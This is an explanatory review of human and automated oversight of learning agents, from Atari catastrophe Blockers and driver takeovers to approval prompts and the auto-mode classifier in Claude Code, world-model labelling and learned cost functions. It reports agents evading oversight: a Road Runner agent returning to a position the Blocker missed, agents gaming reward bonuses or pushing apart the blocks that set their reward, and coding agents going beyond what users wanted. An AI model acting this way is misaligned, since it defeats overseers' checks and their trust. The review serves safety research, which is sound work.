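In the game Road Runner, an agent can score more by losing a life at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level instead of playing the harder second level. Agents without oversight are known to discover this trick.

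The first version of the Road Runner Blocker was trained on 20,000 labelled frames, and for a long time deaths were rare. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. That position looked unlike other positions, and the Blocker presumably did not detect the danger.

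The agent can learn to get past the Blocker without any intention to deceive. It tries many things at random, and any fatal move the Blocker misses earns extra points, so the agent learns to repeat it. Suppose a Blocker misses one dangerous position in a thousand. An agent that entered dangerous positions at random would get past it once in a thousand attempts, but an agent rewarded for getting past it will learn to return to the missed position every time. The Blocker's accuracy on held-back records from the first few hours is a poor guide to how often this will happen, because the agent had not yet found that position when the overseer was watching.

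The researchers looked through the training frames for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

The overseers were two of the people who had invented the rule and knew it exactly, but they made mistakes applying it to thousands of frames at less than a second each. I would therefore attribute the failure mainly to how they applied the rule, although one could call it a failure of specification because the labels were the specification and some were wrong. The deaths that remained after the correction also suggest that the classifier had not learned the whole rule even from better labels.

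### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's working time with the formula

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs for one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person must watch to see one such example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. The product is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

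ρ was low at first because an untrained agent keeps heading for the forbidden strip at the bottom of the screen, which gives the overseer many actions to block. After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the strip, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided the strip this reliably, collecting the same 120 examples to train the classifier would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous oversight.

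A safer agent provides less data for training the Blocker that replaces its human overseer. Even a careful agent may still need a Blocker, because it can forget what it has learned or meet something new. Penalties make the data scarcer, since they teach the agent to avoid the situations that need labels. In Space Invaders, an agent that the overseer had stopped from shooting the left-hand barrier stayed to the left of it, where it avoided penalties, and for many episodes never went near the other two barriers. The researchers estimated that labelling would take 70 hours at that rate. They solved the problem by starting some episodes with the player in the centre or on the right.

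Agents encounter other hazards only after getting far into a task. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge they could fall from. A person would have needed at least a year to watch all those frames.

One remedy is to make unsafe situations more common during labelling. In *Look Before You Leap* (2021), Xu, Liu and colleagues withheld the penalty for hitting an obstacle during this phase, so that their simulated agents would not learn to avoid it too soon. They also sometimes started an agent right beside the obstacle. Labelling took about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for a four-legged walking robot. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) takes another approach, using a controller that plans with a world model to generate the Blocker's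 training data. This is meant to reduce the amount of data needed.

These tricks carry no physical risk in a simulator. On a real machine, the first would mean keeping the learner reckless and close to the hazard, and relying on a person to stop it every time. An overseer who misses one dangerous action in a hundred has a 70 per cent chance of missing at least one out of 120. Saunders and colleagues also suggest letting the overseer rest while the agent is in familiar territory. But then the program that decides when to call the overseer back must not miss any new danger. The proofs about asking for help address this problem.

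### Hazards that need an early decision

All three Atari experiments used what the researchers call locally avoidable catastrophes, which the agent can still avoid just before they happen. The Pong paddle, for example, can always move up just before it enters the strip, so the overseer only has to notice that it is about to enter. Losing a point in Pong is often unavoidable by the time the ball is about to pass the paddle, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier. An overseer would have to be good at the game to block that mistake.

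Xu and colleagues tested this limit with a simulated puck that must reach a target without entering a forbidden area. The puck's top speed is 0.025 per step. In one version, its speed can change by 0.025 per step, so it can stop at once. In the other, its speed can change by only 0.002 per step, so stopping from top speed takes about 13 steps. A Blocker that checks only the next action worked in the first version but failed in the second, because by the time the next step would take the puck into the forbidden area, no action could prevent it.

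Their own method uses a longer look-ahead. Before each action, a world model predicts the next several steps, and four Blocker networks rate each predicted step. If the highest average rating exceeds a threshold, a planner picks a different action. With this method, the puck caused almost no catastrophes in either version. However, the researchers had to know the task well enough to choose a long enough look-ahead. The world model can also mispredict what an action does, as the one for the pan of wax did.

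### When a person stops the agent early

A human overseer can also look ahead, but this makes their decisions harder to learn from. Someone who sees a collision coming may stop the agent while it is still in a harmless place, and a learner may then wrongly mark that place as dangerous.

Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a model of when people press the button. If c is the cost function and π is the policy that the overseer believes the agent is following, the probability of a stop in state s is

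P(stop) = 1 − exp(−α·E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)]),

where the sum covers everything the agent would do from s onwards. The numbers α and γ describe how cautious the overseer is. Suppose α is 1 and the only harm ahead has a cost of 1. If γ is 0.8, the overseer stops the agent with a probability of 10 per cent when the harm is ten steps away and 47 per cent when it is two steps away. If γ is 0.98, the figures are 56 and 62 per cent, so the second overseer will often step in long before anything looks wrong.

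The learner searches for cost functions that would make it probable that the overseer stopped it when they did and let it continue when they did not. In a simulation with one goal and five hazards, an agent that learned this way over 100 rounds of feedback avoided the hazards better than three agents trained without feedback, and earned about five times the reward of the best of those three. But a program that followed the formula exactly provided the feedback, so the simulation shows only that the method works if overseers behave as the formula assumes.

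The researchers then checked the assumption with 100 volunteers, who watched nine videos of a simulated agent and said whether and when they would stop it. The paper shows results for four of the videos. In three of these, the formula came close to the volunteers' median stopping time for at least one of several values of γ. This is a lenient test, since a different γ could fit each video. No agent learned from the volunteers' answers.

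Under the formula, silence also counts as evidence that a place is safe. If an overseer looks away while the agent drives over the same hazard ten times, the learner will infer that the hazard is harmless, because it can't distinguish an overseer who approves from one who isn't watching. For a place with a cost of 1, again with α = 1, the formula gives ten silences in a row a probability of only about 1 in 22,000.

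### Learning from drivers who take over

A driver who takes the wheel from a self-driving car stops the car's action, and the car's computer can also record what the driver does next. Robot researchers have used such corrections for years. *UniIntervene++* (2026) traces the approach from HG-DAgger, in which the supervisor decides when to take over, to Sirius, which also treats takeovers as a sign of how much the person trusted the robot.

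*From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving agent without a reward function. Whenever the human driver takes over, the algorithm assigns a value of +1 to the driver's action and −1 to the action the agent had intended. It then spreads these values to earlier and similar situations, so the agent learns to prefer actions that do not lead to a takeover. The researchers compared the algorithm with other methods in a simulator that counts collisions.

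| Who or what was driving | Steps | Collisions during training | Collisions per 1,000 steps | Test drives that reached the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone, learning from reward | 1,000,000 | about 7,440 | 7.4 | 77% |
| Agent learning from takeovers | 50,000 | 32 | 0.6 | 83% |
| Person throughout | 50,000 | 23 | 0.5 | 97% |

The total numbers of collisions differ by a factor of about 230, but much of that comes from the length of training, since learning from takeovers needed only a twentieth of the steps. The person's presence also cut collisions per step by a factor of about twelve. Even so, 32 collisions occurred under human oversight, although the driver could intervene at any time and was in control for 30 per cent of the steps.

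The researchers also trained a real vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and cars. They report about two hours of training, although 100,000 steps at ten per second would take nearly three. Takeovers fell at first, rose at around 50,000 steps when the traffic became more complicated, and then fell until the vehicle could complete the route alone. It also managed a second route that it had not trained on. The researchers did not compare it with any other method on the road.

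A falling takeover rate does not by itself show that a car has become safer, because the driver may be intervening less either because the car has improved or because the driver has grown used to it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that fewer interventions do not mean improvement if failures increase. It recommends recording separately what the robot did alone, what the person did and what happened after the robot resumed control. It also recommends counting a task as assisted if a person intervened, even if the robot finished it.

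Takeovers are also rare and unevenly spread. Self-driving buses tend to need help at the same few places on their routes, according to *DTCCL* (2025), and a planner that simply imitates the few corrections easily overfits to them. When *Learning from Human Driving* (2026) limited human intervention to 1,500 frames, its driving model got much worse, possibly worse than the existing system used for comparison. The paper suggests that the model may have had too little data to predict when a person would take over. *CoReVLA* (2025) collects takeovers in an immersive driving simulator, where a late takeover cannot injure anyone.

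The largest of these studies, *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), collected 11,162 takeovers from production cars in ordinary traffic in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Only some of the takeovers involved immediate danger. More than a third were about navigation, such as a car failing to follow the route, and another third were about lane changes.

Drivers often take over too late, or when the car is driving well. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian one second later than they should, a model that imitates the recording learns to brake one second late. Ren and colleagues generate alternatives for the six seconds before each takeover. They shift the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, and add variations on the car's plans in case the driver had no good reason to intervene. A second network, trained on normal driving and on the takeovers, scores the candidates.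 The best candidate replaces the recording only if it scores clearly higher, which happened in about a third of cases.

They tested the resulting models on 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeover recordings. The model already in the cars got through 70.9 per cent of them without a collision or other failure. Training on direct imitation of the drivers raised this to 75.3 per cent, and training on the corrected recordings raised it to 81.6 per cent. Direct imitation made the car much better at left turns across traffic, but slightly worse at handling vehicles that cut in and at passing obstacles with oncoming traffic. The other road users in these scenes repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so the percentages are not accident rates. The comparison still shows that takeover data contain a good deal of information about what drivers want, and that taking the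 drivers' timing literally loses some of it.

The same work has no safety guarantee while the data are being collected, so the driver is the only safeguard against the model's mistakes until the cars receive the update. In *UniIntervene++*, a learned agent decides when to intervene, chooses the correction and returns control. This agent imitates the human overseer and replaces them sooner than in the Atari experiments, but a human can still take over as a last resort if the agent misses something.

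### People who approve the actions of software agents

Millions of people could now produce this kind of data at their desks. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so the 97 per cent figure doesn't show how often users miss a dangerous one. Measuring that would require planting dangerous commands among the requests.

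Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. In each session, the study replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after fifty or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent), and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

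The testers were not working on their own projects and had no data of their own at risk, so people who guard their own data may well do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its classifier could replace the requests, which interrupt its customers. Even so, a drop from 17 to 5 per cent within a session is hard to explain except by habit or fatigue, and an overseer who labels thousands of frames for a Blocker faces the same monotony. People also added very little to the classifier, which blocked 137 of the 143 commands that they refused. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

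Approval differs from oversight during training in several ways. The Atari agent received a penalty for each blocked action and changed its policy accordingly, whereas a refusal in Claude Code redirects the agent within the session but does not immediately retrain it. The Atari overseers had no other task, while a programmer who is asked for approval is busy with something else. If an Atari overseer stopped paying attention, a dangerous action went ahead, but a command that needs approval does not run until someone approves it. This makes approval safer if that person reads the request.

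Users can also turn off the approval requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom but don't interrupt it much more often. The classifier has been the default on most of Anthropic's plans since August 2026, so here too an automatic check has replaced the person.

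In an early test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier that checks the agent's actions missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It also wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user, so it has far fewer chances to find an unsafe action that gets through than the Road Runner agent had in 16 million frames. The classifier never sees the agent's own explanations, so they cannot affect its decisions.

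In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. Asking an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes), for example, does not give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

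## Experiments in which people judge imagined behaviour before the agent acts

An overseer who blocks actions in the real environment has to catch every dangerous one before it takes effect, often in less than a second. Judging imagined behaviour removes this time pressure. The agent learns a world model from recordings, uses it to generate short clips of things it might do, and shows them to a person, who marks the unsafe ones before the agent acts in the world. If a clip shows a car driving into a ditch, nobody is hurt, and the person can watch it again before answering.

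*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation". In this method, people judge imagined behaviour before the agent acts, because the agent isn't told how its environment works or which states are unsafe.

### How ReQueST chooses what to ask

ReQueST starts with a model that generates plausible starting situations and a dynamics model that predicts the next state after each action. According to Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, the training data can come from random behaviour or from safe demonstrations. The user labels each step of an imagined trajectory, for example as good, neutral or unsafe, and a reward model made up of several neural networks learns to predict the labels.

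Clips of random behaviour would waste most of the user's time, so ReQueST searches for a trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

J(τ) scores how useful the user's labels would be, p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the dynamics model, and λ sets the weight given to realism. If λ is 0, the clip may jump between states that no real agent could visit in that order. Labels for such states can still be informative, and the best value of λ differed between tasks.

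ReQueST uses four versions of J. The first selects states on which the networks disagree. If four networks estimate the chance that a state is unsafe at 5, 10, 90 and 95 per cent, a label for that state is more informative than one for a state that all four put at 5 per cent. The second selects states with the highest predicted reward, which exposes behaviour that the reward model greatly overrates. The third selects states with the lowest predicted reward, which supplies dangerous examples. In a car-racing game, it produced clips of the car leaving the road as fast as it could. The fourth selects states unlike any the user has labelled.

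Because the models are neural networks, a computer can calculate how a small change in each action would change the total score. It adjusts all the actions to raise the score and repeats this until the score stops rising. The user labels the clip, the reward model learns from the labels, and the search starts again. Once the user is satisfied, the agent starts acting, using model predictive control. It predicts the results of many action sequences, carries out the start of the one with the highest predicted reward, and plans again.

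In the two-dimensional experiment, a point had to cross a square to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right, near the trap, during testing. A program that knew the true rewards supplied the labels. Agents that gathered their data by acting in the training version soon found the goal and never learned about the trap, so they crashed in roughly three quarters of the tests. ReQueST generated imagined states in and around the trap, learned to detect all the unsafe ones, and reduced the crash rate from about 90 per cent to zero. It reached the goal in only about 60 to 80 per cent of tests, and in the rest it presumably avoided the trap without reaching the goal.

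This test was easy for ReQueST because the researchers had programmed the dynamics of the square instead of having the agent learn them, and the search could choose any states, including unreachable ones. ReQueST also had no advantage over the other methods when training and testing began in the same corner. In the car-racing game, it learned the dynamics from images and earned a reward of up to about 1,700, while the alternatives stayed below 1,000. But that world model was trained on recordings of random driving, which on a real road would have been as dangerous as any exploration by the agent.

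### Contractors, apples and a cliff

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, had people provide both the recordings and the labels. Their agent has a first-person view of a simulated 3D arena and tries to eat three apples by walking up to them. Two lie in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In the cliff-edge task, the arena has no walls and the agent must not fall off. In the dangerous-blocks task, it must not touch two red blocks.

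Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena, with instructions to go everywhere, look at everything and stay safe. They produced about 15,000 recordings, each up to 15 seconds long. A dynamics model learned from these recordings to predict the images that would follow any sequence of actions.

Contractors then judged imagined clips by drawing reward sketches, curves that show how well the agent is doing at each moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and had to drop straight to the minimum if the agent came too close to the edge or a block. Sketching rewards took eight hours for 500 clips of random behaviour and two hours for another 200 that the computer had optimised for the highest or lowest predicted reward. When acting, the agent imagined 128 action sequences of 100 steps each, carried out the first 50 steps of the best one and planned again.

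In the cliff-edge task, ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than ordinary reinforcement learning, and the agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its episodes. The ordinary agent learned to eat all three, but only after more than 900 falls, even in the best case. It received a penalty for each fall, and it failed to learn the task when the researchers increased the penalty.

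Every fall counted during ReQueST's training was a contractor's mistake. The researchers had not tried hard to prevent these falls and think that incentives for care could bring the number close to zero. The method thus shifts exploration from the agent to people, who already recognise dangers such as cliffs. This is useful in an arena that anyone can walk around, but much less so for helicopter flight, which few people can explore safely.

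The distance between the blocks determines the reward that an ordinary agent receives, so the blocks stand for a part of the agent's own machinery. That agent learned to push them as far apart as possible, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode, and it ate hardly any apples. ReQueST was the only method that managed the task, although it touched the blocks more often than it fell off the cliff, especially in small arenas. It succeeded partly because of its design, since its rewards came from the sketches and moving the blocks gained it nothing. The researchers also had to start each episode with the agent facing the arena, because the dynamics model otherwise predicted blocks in arbitrary places.

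Rahtz and colleagues tested whether the contractors' accidents had been useful by discarding every recording that contained one. They then retrained the dynamics model, collected new sketches and retrained the reward models. The agent's safety in the final tests did not change significantly in either task.

The method still depended partly on things that a real application would lack. A programmed bonus rewarded a sudden drop in predicted reward close to an apple, which was meant to indicate that the agent had eaten it. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. More seriously, the researchers chose the reward model's settings by how well the resulting agent did in the real arena. With a dangerous machine, each of those trials could have caused harm, and the count of training accidents excludes them. The researchers would have preferred to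 test the agent inside the dynamics model, but the model's images did not stay coherent for a whole episode.

### Letting the person drive in the simulator

In DROPJ, the latest version of this approach, a person creates the clips by driving inside the world model with the arrow keys, occasionally leaving the road on purpose. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) tested DROPJ on the same car-racing game, where ten 30-second drives were enough. When they ran ReQueST on that game, the computer needed over three minutes to synthesise each 50-step clip, and about four hours for the 75 clips behind one of its best models.

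The computer then cuts the drives into short clips and shows them in pairs. The person says whether each clip is safe and, only if both are, which one is better. These answers become a number μ, the target for the probability that the first clip is the better one. If only the first clip is safe, μ is 1. If both are safe and the person prefers the first, μ is 0.75. If both are unsafe, or equally good, it is 0.5. The reward model predicts this probability as

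p = 1/(1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂))),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it assigns to the two clips. A target of 0.75 is met exactly when R₁ exceeds R₂ by ln 3, or about 1.1. A target of 1 is never quite met, so training keeps pushing the safe clip's reward further above the unsafe one's.

Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained this way prioritise safety. The proof shows that safety answers have a stronger effect on the model during training, which is a reason to expect safer driving but does not put an upper bound on the number of accidents. The scheme also treats any two unsafe clips as equally bad, so it cannot teach the agent to prefer briefly touching the kerb to driving a long way across the grass.

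Very few people provided the labels. One main labeller answered 500 questions in about 66 minutes, and a second repeated the exercise. The researchers added one change at a time and compared the best model of each kind over ten drives.

| Change | Effect on the game's reward | Effect on driving over grass |
|---|---|---|
| A person drives to make the clips, instead of ReQueST's search | Higher, but not clearly (p = 0.06) | No difference |
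| The person also compares clips and judges their safety, instead of labelling single steps | Higher (p = 0.0002) | Less (p = 0.015) |
| Safety questions added to comparisons that allow ties | Lower (p = 0.006) | Less (p = 0.02) |

With the safety questions, the car slowed down for bends and almost never left the road. The model trained on the second labeller's answers never touched the grass in its test drives and earned about 2,090 points. A conventional agent with access to the true rewards earned about 2,800, but it spent about 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

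DROPJ tolerated many mistakes about which of two safe clips was better. When the researchers reversed answers about unsafe clips, it coped with an error rate of up to about 10 per cent but broke down at around 15 per cent. Among pairs that included an unsafe clip and that both labellers answered, the two disagreed on only 2 per cent. But they both skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, some because the case was debatable and some because the world model had produced nonsense, so the low rate of disagreement applies to the clearer clips.

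Kazantzidis and colleagues recorded 600 episodes of their own driving to train the world model, and sometimes took unsafe actions deliberately. They describe the training as completely safe because the agent never acts in the real game before deployment, but that description leaves out the recordings. For real machines, they recommend that the recordings include past failures or controlled ones, such as a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones.

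### Whether a model built from safe data can show an accident

If nobody in a robot's recordings ever lets go of a cup, a world model trained on them might show the cup staying in the air after the gripper opens. A person with a correct idea of safety would truthfully call that clip safe, but the real cup would break. More labels would not help, because the clip omits the fall. A model built from colour video also cannot depict a hazard that the video does not capture, such as the temperature of wax.

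The strongest evidence for this worry comes from driving. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) notes that driving datasets contain almost no collisions, because drivers resolve most dangerous situations in time. The researchers took 100 dashcam recordings of real accidents and gave two existing world models, Vista and GEM, an image from half a second before impact and the path the car actually took. They also trained their own model on routine driving and about 6,200 clips of real crashes, with extra weight on the parts of the image that contain other road users.

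| Test | Vista | GEM | Model also trained on crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined the collision half a second before it happened | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Imagined a collision in harmless clips from the same collection | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Chose to drive on before a pedestrian dummy began to cross | 100% | not tested | 90% |
| Chose to brake once the dummy was crossing | 30% | not tested | 100% |

The existing models avoided the collisions by making a van vanish, speeding up the car ahead to match the car behind, or braking the camera car although its given path did not include braking. A person judging the models' clips would have seen an accident in about one in ten.

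The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the third model had trained on other videos from the same accident collection, while the footage may have been unlike Vista's and GEM's training data. The dummy tests partly avoid this problem, because their images came from a research van and the third model had not trained on any of them. A human drove the van, and the models only had to choose between driving on and braking, at 30 moments before the crossing and 30 during it. In Vista's clips, the dummy stayed at a constant distance, so driving on looked harmless.

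World models of robot arms show a similar pattern. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave world models commands that should fail, such as a grip too weak to hold the object, and scored how often the models depicted the failure. Further training on mostly successful demonstrations raised one model's completion of ordinary tasks from 14 to 92 per cent but lowered its score for depicting failures from 48.7 to 23.1. The first failure score is hard to interpret, because a model that seldom depicts success may depict failure whether or not the command should fail. A larger version scored 12.8 both before and after the training. Automated judges, checked against human annotations, produced these scores.

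*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that planning makes such errors more dangerous, because it favours actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose an agent compares 128 sequences, 50 of which would end in a fall, and the model wrongly shows a safe ending for one such sequence in a hundred. If the errors are independent, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one of the 50 looks safe. If that sequence also seems to lead to the most apples, the agent will choose it. A model that is accurate on recorded behaviour can still make these errors. *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that several models can fit the same recordings perfectly and still disagree about actions that nobody took.

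The cliff-edge result is evidence against the worry, because discarding the recorded falls made no significant difference. The sketching rule probably explains much of this. Contractors gave the minimum score as soon as the agent came near the edge, so the dynamics model had to show the edge getting closer but not the fall itself. Safe recordings contain plenty of views from near the edge. The test was also mild, because few of the original recordings contained accidents and removing them changed the data very little.

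Some models can also depict failures that were absent from their latest training data. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes a robot world model, Prophet, that was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations but still produced realistic failures, such as the arm stopping short of its target or drifting away after touching it. Successful demonstrations contain the ordinary movements that make up these failures, but not the physics needed to depict a cup shattering.

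A crude world model can be enough when the hazard is a visible place. With 25 recorded episodes instead of 600, the DROPJ world model could barely reproduce a bend, yet the car still mostly kept off the grass. With 10 episodes, the car could hardly drive. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers changed the colours of both the road and the grass, probably because the reward model had learned to recognise safety by colour.

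So safe data may be enough when people can see danger approaching and label the states just before it as off limits. Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that their method partly relies on such near-unsafe states, and that there are hardly any when a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. Wide margins also hinder the agent more when the hazard lies on the way to the goal, as the blocks did.

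Otherwise the model needs records of harm. Carmakers can use videos of other people's accidents, but the makers of a new kind of machine have none. They could instead have the agent treat every unfamiliar imagined state as unsafe, as the filter of Seo and colleagues does. Cao and Bansal tested that filter in a simulation where a robot arm worked near a vase. It had the fewest failures of the methods they compared, but it often stalled before finishing the task. Cao and Bansal's own filter let the arm back away from the vase and continue, but it needs new images from a robot that is already moving, so it cannot correct the clips that a person judged beforehand.

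## Experiments that learn a cost function from labels and preferences

When an agent acts in the real environment and gets feedback afterwards, the overseer watches a recording of what happened, so no world model has to simulate accidents correctly. If the agent drops a cup and it breaks, the recording shows this, provided the camera was pointing at the cup.

These experiments follow the same loop. The agent runs its current policy and records the trajectories. An overseer, or a script in their place, labels some trajectories safe or unsafe, or picks the safer of two. A neural network learns a cost function that fits these judgments. The agent then trains to earn reward while keeping the learned cost within a limit, and the loop repeats with the new policy.

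People label a trajectory only after the agent has run it, so learning from the labels can make the agent repeat a harm less often but cannot prevent the first one. That may be acceptable for a robot that scratches a wall while it learns, but not for one that could injure a patient. Unlike the methods below, the log-barrier method, which also learns from people's answers, is designed to keep every policy it runs within the limits.

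### One label for a hundred steps

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a yard in 100 steps and clips a parked bicycle at step 63. An overseer watches the recording and labels the run "unsafe". Any combination of one or more steps could explain that label, which leaves about 10³⁰ possibilities. Working out which steps were unsafe is called credit assignment. A "safe" label is far more informative, because it means that all 100 steps were safe.

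Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, ask the overseer to mark a stretch of behaviour unsafe if it contains even one unsafe step. If p(s, a) is the estimated probability that action a in state s is safe, the probability that the whole stretch is safe is the product of its p values. This product shrinks towards zero over long stretches. If every step is 95 per cent likely to be safe, a stretch of 100 steps has a 0.6 per cent chance of being safe, and one of 1,000 steps has practically none. When the researchers trained a network to estimate p by making the observed labels as likely as possible under this product, training failed because the corrections to the network either exploded or vanished.

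Their method, RLSF, minimises a simpler loss instead:

L = −E[y Σ log p(sₜ, aₜ) + (1 − y) Σ log(1 − p(sₜ, aₜ))],

where y is 1 for a stretch labelled safe and 0 for one labelled unsafe. In effect, every step inherits the label of its stretch. For the robot in the yard, 99 of the 100 inherited labels are wrong, but other runs can correct them. The best-fitting estimate is

p(s, a) = g/(g + b),

where g counts how often the step occurs in safe stretches and b how often it occurs in unsafe ones. RLSF assigns a cost of 1 if p is below one half and 0 otherwise.

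Suppose rolling along the open path occurs in 60 safe runs and 20 unsafe ones. Its p is 0.75, so its cost is 0. Hitting a bicycle occurs only in unsafe runs, so its p is 0 and its cost is 1. Steering into the narrow gap beside the bicycles occurs in 6 safe runs and 8 unsafe ones. Its p is 0.43, so its cost is also 1, although the robot can pass through the gap without touching anything.

In this idealised version, all the errors are on the cautious side. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within the budget on the learned cost is also within it on the true cost. The proof requires correct labels and data on every state and action, so somebody must already have tried the dangerous ones. The formula tolerates some missed hazards, because an unsafe step still gets a cost of 1 as long as the overseer catches it more than half of the time. SABRE, by contrast, can fail because of a single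 wrong label. If the overseer never notices a hazard, the formula gives the unsafe step a cost of 0, however many runs the overseer labels.

Too much caution can also perpetuate itself. A robot that avoids the gap collects no more safe runs through it, so it gets no data that would correct the learned cost function. Chirra and colleagues suspect this loop was one reason their agents became overly cautious when the researchers kept only the most recent labels.

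RLSF converts each state to a short code that similar states share. It requests a label for a run only if the run contains enough codes that haven't appeared in any labelled run, so it makes fewer requests as the agent's behaviour becomes familiar. In one task, with about 2,000 labelled runs, this rule worked better than choosing runs at random or choosing those for which the network's predictions were least certain.

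Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on eleven simulated control tasks and three driving scenes. A script produced the labels from the simulator's hidden cost, and no people took part. The table compares some of the trained agents with the best run of an agent that received the true cost.

| Task | Labels | Runs labelled | Violations, RLSF | Violations, true cost known | RLSF's reward relative to the other agent |
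|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle (stay inside a boundary) | One per 500 steps | 890 | 1.9% of steps | 0.4% | 80% |
| Car Circle (the same, harder to steer) | One per 500 steps | 1,063 | 0.54% | 0.84% | 65% |
| HalfCheetah (obey a speed limit) | One per 1,000 steps | 4,113 | 0.06% | 0.42% | 76% |
| Hopper (obey a speed limit) | One per 1,000 steps | 1,925 | 0.29% | 0.19% | 83% |
| Point Goal (avoid obstacles) | One per step | 7,892 | 35 per run, limit 40 | 34 | 94% |
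| Car Goal (avoid obstacles) | One per step | 3,867 | 41 per run, limit 40 | 42 | 89% |

These are good results for such sparse labels. However, the first four tasks allow no violations, and 1.9 per cent of a 500-step run is nine or ten steps outside the boundary. In the driving scenes, RLSF was about as safe as an agent that knew the true cost.

The obstacle tasks needed a label for every step because the agent touches an obstacle only briefly. When each label covered a longer stretch, the learned cost in Point Goal was much too high and performance dropped sharply. The driving scenes also needed step-by-step labels, because an untrained driver behaved so badly that every longer stretch would have been unsafe. Labelling each step of 7,892 runs of 1,000 steps takes almost 7.9 million labels. At one second each, that is about 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person.

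A cost function learned with one agent can help a second agent avoid some of the first one's accidents. The researchers learned a cost function with a simple agent that can only turn and move forwards or backwards, then used it to train a four-legged agent on the same tasks without new labels. In the boundary task, the four-legged agent broke the rule on 0.18 per cent of steps, compared with 0.63 per cent for one trained on the true cost, but it also earned about a quarter less reward. The transfer worked because the cost depended only on the surroundings, such as the distance to the boundary, and not on the agent's body.

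### When nobody states the budget

RLSF learns the cost but requires a known budget. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) treats both as unknown. A run is safe if its total cost stays within the budget, and the learner receives only a label for each run, safe or unsafe.

Their method, TraCeS, estimates the probability that a run is still safe after each step. The ratio of each estimate to the previous one is a factor qₜ between 0 and 1, and the product of all the factors is the probability P that the whole run is safe. A factor can't exceed 1 because costs are never negative, so a run that has gone over budget cannot become safe again. The loss is

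L = −E[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)].

Chirra and colleagues could not train on this kind of product, but in TraCeS each factor also depends on a learned summary of the run so far. The summary is necessary because the same violation can be harmless early in a run but change the verdict to unsafe later.

The agent then maximises its reward subject to

E[Σ γᵗ log qₜ] ≥ log d,

with d set to 0.9. The right-hand side is −0.105, so it acts as a budget of 0.105. A step that halves the probability of safety uses up 0.69, more than six times the budget.

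Without the discount γ, this condition would guarantee an average estimated safety of at least 90 per cent. The discount weakens the condition because later steps count for less. With γ = 0.99, a step that cuts the probability from 1 to 0.2 after 300 steps uses up only about 0.08, which is within the budget.

Low and Kumar tested TraCeS on twelve simulated tasks with a true budget of 25 violations per run. The labels again came from a script that read the hidden cost. For eight of the tasks, the table gives the average number of violations in test runs after training.

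| Task | True cost and budget known | RLSF, budget known | TraCeS, neither known | Runs labelled, RLSF | Runs labelled, TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 21.5 | 1.6 | 16.2 | 3,244 | 5,830 |
| PointCircle2 | 29.1 | 2.6 | 19.8 | 3,422 | 5,465 |
| CarCircle1 | 23.5 | 33.8 | 11.3 | 7,479 | 4,005 |
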